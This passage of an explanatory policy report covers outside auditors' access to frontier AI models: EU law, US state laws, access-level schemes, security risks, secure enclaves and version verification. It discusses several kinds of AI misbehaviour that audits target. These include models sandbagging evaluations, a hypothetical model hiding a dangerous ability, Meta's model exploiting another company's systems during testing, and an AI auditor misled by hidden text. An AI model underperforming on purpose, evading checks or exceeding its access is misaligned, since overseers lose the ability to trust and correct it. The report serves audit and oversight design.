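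But METR has not yet had to tell a company that a valuable model was too dangerous to use. Unlike Nevada's regulator, it can only publish its opinion and hope that someone acts on it. Anthropic could respond by ending the arrangement. That would make the company look bad, which offers some protection, but it might prefer bad publicity to a long delay.

Government evaluators would have more authority, but they may not always be independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's centre for AI standards, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead of China might not welcome a finding that delays one of those companies' models.

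Deep access for people with some ties to the company is still better than no access. The reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI revealed weak arguments, faulty monitoring and reasons for an attack that outsiders could not have found through a chat window. The social ties will be hard to eliminate while so few people have the skills. It would be easier to guarantee evaluators a fixed term that the company can't end early after a bad report. Without that guarantee, findings unfavorable to the company, such as METR's doubts about the threshold, deserve more weight than reassuring ones, because an evaluator who wants to be invited back has little reason to invent problems.

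## What access do laws, standards and published proposals call for?

METR works inside Anthropic only by invitation, but officials in the European Union now have a legal right to demand similar access. In the United States, outsiders' access still depends mostly on what developers agree to, and several groups have published proposals for what access developers should give.

### High-risk systems in EU law

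The EU's AI Act of 2024 has separate rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those with sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications, and some that are part of regulated products, such as medical devices. General-purpose models include the large language models behind chatbots.

Article 74(13) of the EU AI Act allows national market surveillance authorities, which check products already on sale, to see the source code of a high-risk system on two conditions. The authority must need the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act, and other tests and checks based on the developer's data and documents must have been "exhausted or proved insufficient" (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

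Under the EU AI Act, an authority that suspects a recruitment program marks down women would first study the documentation and training data and run its own tests. It could ask for the code only if these did not settle the matter. The Act doesn't set out how much testing is enough, so a developer could delay a request by suggesting one more test. In Nevada, by contrast, a laboratory reads a slot machine's code before anyone can play it.

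Notified bodies, the firms that also assess medical devices in the EU, can see the "training and trained models" of a high-risk system under point 4.5 of the European Commission's *Annex 7*. This covers the relevant parameters, which would include the system's weights. This access, too, is allowed only after all other reasonable means of checking have failed. The Commission's original 2021 proposal would have given notified bodies the source code instead. The change was sensible, but Article 74(13) still mentions only source code, so an authority that wanted the weights would have to rely on its other powers.

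Neither right is of much use yet, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows the changes marked up in the text of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, also lists the Act as taking full effect in 2028.

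### General-purpose models in EU law

Article 92, which covers general-purpose models, took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, may evaluate a model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the information it already has is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, which is a large-scale risk from the most capable models. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

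Before requesting access, the AI Office must consult a board of national representatives. Its request must give reasons, a deadline and the possible fines for refusing. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

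The Act describes the access only as "APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", so developers could have disputed whether it included weights. In July 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* specified that the European Commission can request the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while using it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the tests, which makes it harder for the developer to prepare its next model for them. The regulation came into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

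The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, supported these powers when they were in draft. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, cited METR's 2025 test of OpenAI's o3 model. METR had warned that its set-up could not reliably catch a model underperforming on purpose (sandbagging) and that it lacked information it needed to interpret the results. Uuk concluded that detecting sandbagging required access to the model's internal reasoning. In the sandbagging game run by Taylor and colleagues, fine-tuning worked better than reading a model's activations. An official with a copy of the weights could use both methods.

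Uuk also wanted the rules to cover how long an evaluation should last and to guarantee access to versions of the model without safeguards. The final regulation does not mention either, though officials with the same access as employees could presumably use those versions. Unlike the draft, it requires outside experts to declare their interests. When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider contracts with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months. The EU's medicines regulator considers industry jobs held in the previous three years. But Uuk would let experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, because so few other people are qualified.

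It is less clear whether the Commission can examine a model before its release. Stan reported that it can. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer might contest an early request. In urgent cases, the Commission can order a developer not to put a model on the market, but only if it has preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the law.

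The Commission will also need staff to use these powers. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The lowest of Stein and colleagues' rough estimates for auditing the US industry was 100. Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office began by asking for documents, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

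### How trade agreements limit demands for code

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, a trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from making access to source code a condition for selling, importing or using software that belongs to someone from another member country. The ban also covers algorithms expressed in that code. A regulator or court can still demand the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding", provided there are safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

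If a Canadian company sold an AI model in the United States, a regulator that suspected a backdoor could demand the training code for its investigation. A rule that every developer must hand over its code before selling anything would be harder to defend. To defend it, the regulator might argue that it examines each model specifically, or use the agreement's general exceptions, which include measures necessary to protect public morals or human life. A Canadian slot machine manufacturer could object to Mississippi's demand for source code on the same grounds, and would probably get the same reply. Voting machines are simpler, because governments buy them and the agreement's digital trade chapter does not apply to government procurement.

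Article 19.16 restricts AI audits only in some cases. It does not prevent an American state from demanding code from an American developer, and the EU is not a party to the agreement. Model weights probably don't count as source code, because they are numbers that nobody wrote or can read as a program, but a company could argue that they are part of a protected algorithm. In 2023 the United States stopped supporting similar clauses in World Trade Organization talks, to leave itself more room to regulate technology companies.

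### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, but a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published frameworks and incident reports. Neither law requires an outside audit or gives auditors a right to access a model.

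Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. How much the audits achieve will depend on what auditors can see. An auditor who reads only the safety framework and some meeting minutes can confirm that the company followed its own procedures, but not that its tests measured the model's real abilities.

### The White House accord

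At the federal level, developers have made promises instead. In September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a four-point agreement with President Trump on internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reported that the White House announced no way to enforce it. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said it was very hard for outsiders to get into these models.

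The companies set a deadline of 31 December, by which each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" (the White House, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance. Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

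The published commitments don't specify what access the auditors will have. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that only sends questions to the model, or one whose staff work inside the company, as METR's do at Anthropic. The companies and auditors will settle this in their contracts, which the companies have not promised to publish.

### "Appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice

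The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commits signatories with the most capable models to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Companies don't have to sign it, and Meta refused, but those that do can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act.

Under the Code, developers can meet the word "appropriate" by following best practice, matching the state of the art, or doing something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues explain that best practice means the methods developers generally accept as best for assessing and reducing systemic risks, and that the state of the art goes beyond this. This approach is weak because developers help set the standard they have to meet. If they all offer evaluators little more than a chat window, a company that does the same can claim to follow best practice.

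The Code is clearer about time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most systemic risks and kinds of evaluation. Evaluators had only a few days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that autumn. The 20 days are a benchmark, not a fixed minimum, so a signatory could argue that a simple test needs less time. One drawback of a longer period is that the developer may keep changing the model while evaluators are testing it.

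Evaluators should also get the system prompt, training data, test sets and earlier results where these are relevant to the risk. Apollo Research (2026) notes that developers must carry out state-of-the-art evaluations of several risks, including loss of control of a model. This duty could become an argument for deeper access if the best available tests turn out to require access to activations or the ability to fine-tune the model.

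### Three access levels for evaluators

Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to make "appropriate" more concrete. Each level includes everything in the one before. The paper matches the levels, in order, to the Code's three standards.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, chain of thought, versions from different points in training, a version without refusals, and the ability to turn safety filters off | Fine-tuning on any data, token probabilities, control over how the system picks tokens, and the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator chooses, and full access to the filters |
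| Information | System prompt, the model's tools, risky topics in the training data, statements about internal tests, and how well safeguards perform | Tool configurations, settings and detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds, and rules on employees' access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
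| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Significant jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Even AL1 lets an evaluator switch off the model's filters and use a version that doesn't refuse requests, neither of which an ordinary customer can do. The evaluator can then tell whether the model failed to answer a dangerous question because it lacked the knowledge or because a safeguard stopped it. Charnock and colleagues still count this as black-box access because the evaluator sees only text.

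AL2 mainly adds fine-tuning, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer this level now without serious security risks. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluators who had tried white-box access on a closed model, so AL3 was more experimental.

The levels are vague about time. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as giving evaluators too little time to design their own tests and AL2 as giving them longer, but they set the same minimum of 20 business days for both. They also argue that access, information and time cannot replace one another, since without white-box access even the full training data might not help an evaluator find a backdoor. That is too strong as a general rule, because in Goyal and colleagues' experiment on lies, extra conversations nearly made up for missing activations.

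The levels also depend on how Charnock and colleagues interpret the Code, and they accept that others may interpret it differently. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, also calls for shared access tiers. Google supported that project, so at least one large developer seems interested in agreeing on common terms.

### Four assurance levels for audits

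Brundage and colleagues ask how much confidence in a company as a whole an audit should give the public, then work out what access the auditors would need for that. Their AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, cover the company's staff, records and computers as well as its models.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, chain of thought, logits, some internal information and a few interviews | Abilities that are hard to bring out, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
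| AAL-2 | Months at least | Grey-box access, some training logs and data, records of computing use, past incidents, and interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, the training data, and any system, decision or employee | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
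| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, several independent audit teams and short-notice inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that they queried the model for three weeks and found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor mostly takes the company's word for everything else. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks whether staff followed the release procedure. This can catch carelessness and selective reporting, but the auditor still assumes the company isn't actively lying.

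AAL-3 auditors watch large training runs and release decisions as they happen, and someone other than the company must pay them. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture would not meet the payment condition. AAL-4 is meant for situations as serious as checking an agreement between the United States and China. At this level, auditors might destroy samples of computer hardware to look for tampering.

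Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might be feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only with large investments. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. If the estimates are roughly right, an AAL-1 audit would cost less than testing a new voting system, so cost would be a weak reason for a leading AI company to refuse one.

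The two sets of levels are not equivalent, despite their similar names. An AAL-1 auditor sees logits, whereas an AL1 evaluator sees only text. Charnock and colleagues don't include staff interviews at any level, while Brundage and colleagues expect some even at AAL-1. A company's promise of "level 2 access" is therefore ambiguous unless the company names the scheme.

### AEF-1, a minimum standard

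The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, published the AEF-1 standard in 2025. It sets minimum conditions for an independent evaluation but doesn't specify how deep access must be. According to Charnock and colleagues, evaluators need "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, the standard recommends giving evaluators the system prompt, information about training, the developer's own test results and known weaknesses. Evaluators should also be able to fine-tune the model if customers can.

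SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published an account of how it applies the standard. SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model close to the one customers will use and another without safety training or filters. It chooses its own methods, discloses any funding and never accepts payment that depends on the result. Developers can ask it to remove confidential information before publication, but not to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. If it removes anything, it tells readers whether the cuts materially affect its conclusions.

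If SecureBio considers its access too limited, it says so in its public report. This helps readers but puts only mild pressure on the developer, which can release the model anyway. The word "sufficient" in AEF-1 is flexible enough to suit both a quick check of a chatbot's medical advice and a long study of a model's ability to design viruses. But the developer and the evaluator may disagree about what is sufficient, and the developer controls the model.

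### One model release under each scheme

Suppose a developer plans to release a model on 1 March 2027. The model scored 30% on the company's own test of knowledge about dangerous viruses, and company policy requires stronger safeguards at 50%. But the model underperforms on purpose, and a little fine-tuning would raise its score to 60%. The staff also ran the test several times and reported only the lowest score.

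| Scheme | Would the auditor find the hidden ability? | Would the auditor find the selective reporting? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| AEF-1 | Only if "sufficient" access includes fine-tuning | Only if the developer shares all its results |
| AL1 | Probably not | Only if the developer answers honestly |
| AL2 | Probably, by fine-tuning | Perhaps, if the description of the tests is accurate |
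| AL3 | Probably | Probably, from the full reports and transcripts |
| AAL-1 | Probably not | Probably not |
| AAL-2 | Quite possibly, if the grey-box access includes fine-tuning | Probably, by rerunning tests and interviewing staff |
| AAL-3 | Probably | Very probably |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | Probably, if officials request the weights | Possibly, by requesting employees' level of access |

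An AL2 evaluator has a good chance of finding the model's hidden ability, but could miss the discarded scores by relying on the developer's description of its tests. An AAL-2 auditor is more likely to find those scores, because an interviewee who took part in the tests may mention the other runs. The auditor might still miss the hidden ability if the "grey-box" access in the contract covered only probabilities and a few activations.

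An evaluator at AL1 or AL2 would have to start by Monday 1 February to have 20 business days before the release. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so the auditor would have to start in 2026, perhaps before the developer had finished training the model. That is easier for an auditor who already works with the company than for one who is brought in for each release. The Commission could act only after consulting the board and making a formal request, and might not get access until customers were already using the model.

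The developer might also refuse to allow fine-tuning. Under AEF-1, the evaluator would report that the access was insufficient. Brundage and colleagues would have the auditor draw an unfavourable conclusion from any refusal without a good reason, as financial auditors do when a company withholds its records. The Commission could fine the developer for refusing a valid request. Nevada's gambling regulator could withhold approval until the manufacturer cooperated, so it would not need any of these measures.

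## What security risks does deeper access create, and how can they be reduced?

Developers who refuse deeper access usually cite security. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) write in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* that the leading AI companies worry most that their weights or model designs could leak. They write for Tinfoil, which sells secure computing and so has a commercial interest in this problem. The worry is reasonable, but some kinds of access are much riskier than others.

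### What could leak

A model's weights are its developer's most valuable secret. Anyone with a copy can run the model without paying to train it, remove its safety training and avoid the developer's filters, and the developer can't get the copy back. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), the Google-supported RUSI report on shared access tiers, uses this as an example of accidental exposure. But Meta had given the researchers copies they could pass on, and most audits don't require giving auditors such copies.

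Details of a model's architecture and training are easier to steal because a person can remember them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned a method that halved the computing power it needed could save $50 million on a $100 million training run.

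Auditors often need a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and a criminal could use the same version to plan a cyberattack. Training data and logs may contain users' private information. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, points out that an auditor checking whether a lending system discriminates, for example, might need personal data about loan applicants. Audits also produce a list of ways to get past the model's safeguards, which has to be kept secret too.

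### Who could get what

| Access | Dishonest auditor | Thief who breaches the auditor | Competitor served by the same auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Could sell ways around the safeguards | Could steal the access key and test results | Could learn what the model does badly |
| Black-box, safeguards off | Could use the model to cause harm | Could do the same with a stolen key | Could learn about new abilities before release |
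| Grey-box | Could also work out parts of the architecture | Could steal saved logits and activations | Could learn about design choices |
| White-box, through an interface | Could try to reconstruct the weights | Could steal exported results or misuse the account | Could learn how the model works inside |
| White-box, with a copy | Could sell the weights | Could steal the whole model | Could get the weights if the auditor passed them on |
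| Outside-the-box | Could sell training methods or user data | Could steal documents and logs | Could benefit from what the auditor remembers |

Even an honest auditor may help a company's competitors. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators who work for several AI companies could pass on knowledge without meaning to. An evaluator who has seen one company fix a training problem cannot easily forget the solution when another company describes the same problem.

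Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of each kind of access. They rated the ability to change a model's internals as the riskiest, with a high risk of tampering, bypassed safeguards and misuse. The ability to read the internals carried a high risk of theft. Even ordinary queries carried a medium risk of theft, because a rival can train its own model on the answers.

These ratings are only rough, and some of the threats are hypothetical. The rating for changing a model also depends on which copy the auditor changes. If an auditor fine-tunes a separate copy on the developer's servers and the developer then deletes that copy, customers never use the altered model.

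### What logits reveal about a model

Logits can reveal a model's hidden dimension, the number of activations its final layer receives for each token. This number roughly indicates the model's size, and some developers keep it secret.

One LLaMA model has a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Its final layer calculates each token's logit as a weighted sum of the same 4,096 numbers, so the 32,000 logits can't vary independently.

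In a toy model with two hidden numbers, *a* and *b*, and four tokens, the logits might be *a*, *b*, *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Suppose one prompt gives the logits (1, 0, 1, 1) and another gives (0, 1, 1, −1). A third gives (2, 3, 5, −1), which is twice the first plus three times the second. Every later set of logits will also be a mixture of the first two, so an outsider can conclude that the model has two hidden numbers without seeing them. In a real model, it takes a few thousand prompts before every new set of logits is a mixture of earlier ones, and the number of prompts needed reveals the hidden dimension.

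In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this idea on OpenAI's models, with the company's permission. They found that the ada and babbage models had hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. For less than $20 in total, they also recovered the final layer of both models, apart from a mathematical scrambling that cannot be undone using the logits. Finding the hidden dimensions of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed these dimensions but asked the researchers not to publish them. The researchers estimated that recovering the final layers of these two versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not try.

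OpenAI showed its customers only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, not all the logits, but it also let them make chosen tokens more or less likely. Customers could combine these features to work out the logits they weren't shown.

The attack recovers only the final layer, which is a small part of a model. In a model with 400 billion weights, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden dimension of 16,000, that layer would contain 1.6 billion weights, or 0.4% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers.

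OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. These defences also affect honest customers, who use the same features as attackers, and adding random noise to the logits makes them less useful. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024), which describes the same weakness, concludes that the benefits of methods that exploit it outweigh the harm to developers, partly because customers can use them to notice when a model changes.

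Token probabilities let auditors measure a model's behaviour with fewer queries. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that contracts could deal with the security risk of sharing them. A developer could therefore restrict public access to token probabilities but keep them available to auditors, whom it can identify and sue if they break the contract.

Logits can leak information about the input as well as the model. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that the top logits available through ordinary interfaces could be used to predict, better than chance, many attributes that the query had not asked about. A log that contains logits may therefore not be anonymous even after users' messages are removed.

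### How attackers got into METR's systems

METR had two security incidents in the first half of 2026. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server. A fault in an AI-written app switched off the login check, and an attacker who found the server asked an agent for its access key. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to run about $600,000 worth of queries, according to METR. The queries used credits that the developer had given METR for free.

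METR did not notice because it often runs huge tests and was used to seeing strange error messages. It was not paying for the queries, so no bill arrived, and the key had no spending limit. However, METR's separation of public and private work limited the damage, because the key worked only on public models and the researcher had no access to anything more sensitive.

That separation failed in the second incident. In May, METR's public website for viewing test transcripts had a bug that could have let outsiders read unpublished data. The database behind the site was supposed to contain only results from public models, but METR had accidentally included some sensitive model outputs. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

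Attackers were probing METR's systems at the time, possibly to get access to advanced models, and had tried the same part of the website. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or seen any private data. It had taken the page offline early in the attack but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public applications away from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it could. It had already obtained outside certification of its security controls, so developers should not treat a certificate as proof that an auditor is safe. METR's account is candid, though it showed a draft to several AI companies and made minor wording changes.

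An auditor's mistake can also harm people who have nothing to do with the audit, even if the model's weights stay secret. Meta said its Muse Spark model had internet access during a test because of a misconfiguration by Irregular, an outside testing company. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's systems, according to the statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026).

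### Keeping the model on the developer's computers

With structured access, auditors work through an interface, so a thief who breaks into their office could steal the results of their analyses but not the model.

The interface has to limit what it returns, because raw activations can reveal weights. Suppose part of a layer multiplies each of two inputs by a secret weight and adds the results. If the inputs 2 and 1 give 7, and the inputs 1 and 1 give 5, the weights must be 2 and 3. Real layers have far more weights, but each prompt gives the auditor more equations for working them out.

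A safer interface would run the auditor's probe on the developer's side and return only its scores. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface of this kind, with a checkpoint that controls everything leaving the system. Limiting how much data can leave each day would also help. At two bytes per weight, a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes, so stealing it at one gigabyte a day would take more than two years. But the limit would not protect the model's hidden dimension, because that is a single number.

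Structured access can protect user data too. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes a pilot in which outside researchers studied Dailymotion's video recommendations using private viewing data they could not see. This avoided an extensive legal review. But auditors can run only what the interface supports, and in some designs the developer must read and approve all their code.

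Another option is to bring auditors to the model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting evaluators examine the weights in a secure room, like those governments use for classified documents. Auditors could use any method they liked on the company's computers but could not take files home. Nuclear inspectors already work on site, and the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 of them.

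The METR staff embedded at Anthropic use Anthropic's equipment, so a thief would generally have to breach Anthropic to reach the files they use there. Auditors still leave with whatever they remember. On-site work also requires the developer to provide space, computers and supervision, and the developer may see everything the auditors do. It is less suited to an auditor who wants to test ten companies' models in a week.

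### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave lets two parties use secret data in the same computation without revealing it to each other. The processor encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key that the computer's owner can't read. The developer sends in the weights, the auditor sends in the test questions, and only the agreed results come out. Before sending anything, both sides use remote attestation, which means checking a signed statement from the hardware about the software it is running.

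The software must not leak either side's secrets. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that both sides approve the code before it runs. If the developer wants to hide part of its code, the software can restrict that part to basic operations that cannot send data out of the enclave. The auditor then knows that the hidden code won't copy the questions, even without knowing exactly what that code does.

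In 2024, staff from Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) tested an enclave with GPT-2, an old model, and five rows of a biology dataset. Both were public, so a leak would have exposed no secrets. The first tests with real secrets on both sides followed in 2026, when Google DeepMind allowed evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used unpublished questions from the industry group MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute used its own questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

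Google could not see the questions or the model's responses, and the evaluators could not see the weights, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined wrote the software that coordinated the tests.

Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead below 5%. However, the model was small enough to run on a machine with one AI chip. The evaluators also only sent it questions, so the pilot was a more private form of black-box testing and did not give them deeper access.

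Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, used an enclave to try deeper access on the open model GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company provided the enclave, reading the model's activations took about 33% longer inside it than outside. The enclave slowed ordinary use of the model by only about 7%.

Most of the difference was because the tool for reading activations sends many more instructions to the AI chips, and the enclave has to encrypt them. But the tool was slow even without an enclave. In one set of timings, a step took 0.45 seconds in ordinary use, 1.57 seconds with the tool and 2.17 seconds with the tool in an enclave, so better tools would save more time than faster enclaves. GLM-5.1's weights are public, so this test had no secret model to protect.

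Enclave users must also trust the cloud provider and the chip maker not to conspire against them, according to Trask and colleagues. In the Gemini tests, Google owned both the model and the cloud service. Google would still have needed a chip maker's help or a flaw in the system to read the questions, but a different cloud provider would have given the evaluators more reassurance.

Enclaves can have security flaws. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems in an enclave system built by Meta, including eight serious ones that could have let attackers bypass its privacy protections. One would have let a malicious Meta employee load harmful code after the system had taken the fingerprint of its software. Other researchers have used a device costing about $1,000 to extract the keys that enclaves use to identify themselves.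 An enclave makes theft much harder, but a developer worried about foreign intelligence agencies would still want guards and locked doors around the computers.

*Auditor in a box* proposes putting an AI auditor inside the enclave. An open language model would read the company's private records, answer an agreed question and reveal nothing else. This could keep users' conversations away from human auditors. But the AI auditor could make mistakes or be misled by text hidden in the records, and people outside would have trouble checking its work.

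### Accounts, vetting and contracts

Simpler measures would have prevented much of METR's trouble. Under the principle of least privilege, people get only the access they need for their task. An auditor testing a model's biology knowledge would get an account for that model alone, with a spending limit, and the account would expire automatically. Charnock and colleagues recommend temporary accounts and logs of who opened which files.

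These accounts are easy to set up, but they can obstruct an investigation because auditors often don't know what they need until they find something odd. METR and Redwood Research asked OpenAI for more data after their first visit, and a rigid system would have slowed each request. Developers could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance who approves extra access and how quickly.

Vetting helps keep out people with criminal records, undisclosed employers or large debts, though it takes time and shrinks the already small pool of qualified auditors. It also can't identify everyone who will act dishonestly, as the case of Ronald Harris in Nevada showed. Requiring two people to approve sensitive actions would help by preventing an insider like him from acting alone.

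Contracts can require auditors to keep secrets, delete data and report breaches quickly. These contracts work best against organisations that have money and a reputation to lose. A small nonprofit could not compensate a developer for the theft of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a court can't recover files that have spread online. An overly broad confidentiality clause can stop auditors from warning the public, so the contract should distinguish between technical secrets and findings about safety.

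### Auditors have secrets too

Bucknall and colleagues argue that audits must protect the auditor's secrets as well as the developer's, which they call mutual privacy. A mutual privacy problem exists when each side needs something that the other wants to hide. For example, the auditor may need activations that the developer wants to hide, while the developer wants to monitor the auditor's work, which would reveal test questions the auditor wants to keep secret.

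A developer that knows an auditor's test questions can train its model on them. This can also happen by accident if the questions end up in the training data. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. Some test questions, such as those about weapons, are themselves dangerous.

Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Volkswagen scandal and suggest that Volkswagen could not have recognised emissions tests so precisely without knowing the procedure in detail. AI developers would find it easier to recognise a test. They usually know when an evaluation is taking place and run the model on their own servers, so they wouldn't need software to detect it.

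Evaluators currently tend to send their questions through the developer's own interface, which could let the developer keep them. Some developers promise certain customers that they won't keep the data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that outsiders can verify this. The creators of the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark dealt with the problem by testing OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and withholding their fully private set. An enclave would have let them use the private set.

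This much secrecy has drawbacks, because the public needs some way to judge whether an auditor's tests are any good, and a developer may be able to improve them. After an early audit by METR, then called ARC, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that an accreditation body could check the auditors, and that developers could help by sharing more about their models. An auditor could also publish its questions after the audit if they are not dangerous and it doesn't plan to reuse them.

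Keeping auditors' queries private also makes some thefts harder to detect, because a developer that agrees not to read the queries can't tell from their content that a thief is sending them. The developer could still monitor how many queries arrive and where they come from, which might have exposed the misuse of METR's key without revealing any test questions.

### The companies' case for refusing

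Developers are right to be reluctant to give out copies of their weights. If five auditing firms have copies and each has a 2% chance of losing its copy in any year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or almost 10%. The copying of Dominion's voting software showed how far a program can spread once someone takes it, and a powerful AI model would be useful to many more criminals than voting software.

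Security also takes up staff time. Engineers have to review the auditor's code, supervise visits and remove old accounts, often just before a release, when they are busiest.

However, these arguments apply mainly to copies of the weights and unrestricted exports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a firm academic consensus that secure infrastructure can allow deeper access, though companies have not implemented all feasible measures. Developers also hire researchers from one another, and those researchers know far more about their former employer's methods than most auditors would learn. A company that accepts that risk has a weak case for refusing to let two vetted auditors run probes in a locked room.

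Not all of a company's secrets protect the public. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may want to hide their training data to avoid copyright claims or conceal mishandled data, and may want to obscure which version of a model the evaluators tested. An honest auditor would want to see these records, though a thief might too.

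## How can an auditor verify that the audited model is the one in use?

Customers can rely on an audit only if the product they use is the one the auditor examined. For an AI system, this means that the developer gave the auditor the real model, that the public product uses the same weights, and that nothing else in the system has changed, including the instructions, filters, tools and any program that routes requests to different models.

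*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found that none gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one in the company's published safety tests. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5 used general names such as "gpt-5-main" and did not match them to the dated versions that customers could request. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months. Anthropic did name a fixed version that customers could request, but some of the dangerous-capability scores it reported were the highest from several internal versions. One person did the paper's scoring, although a co-author checked the evidence and the researchers searched for counterexamples.

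### What a matching hash proves

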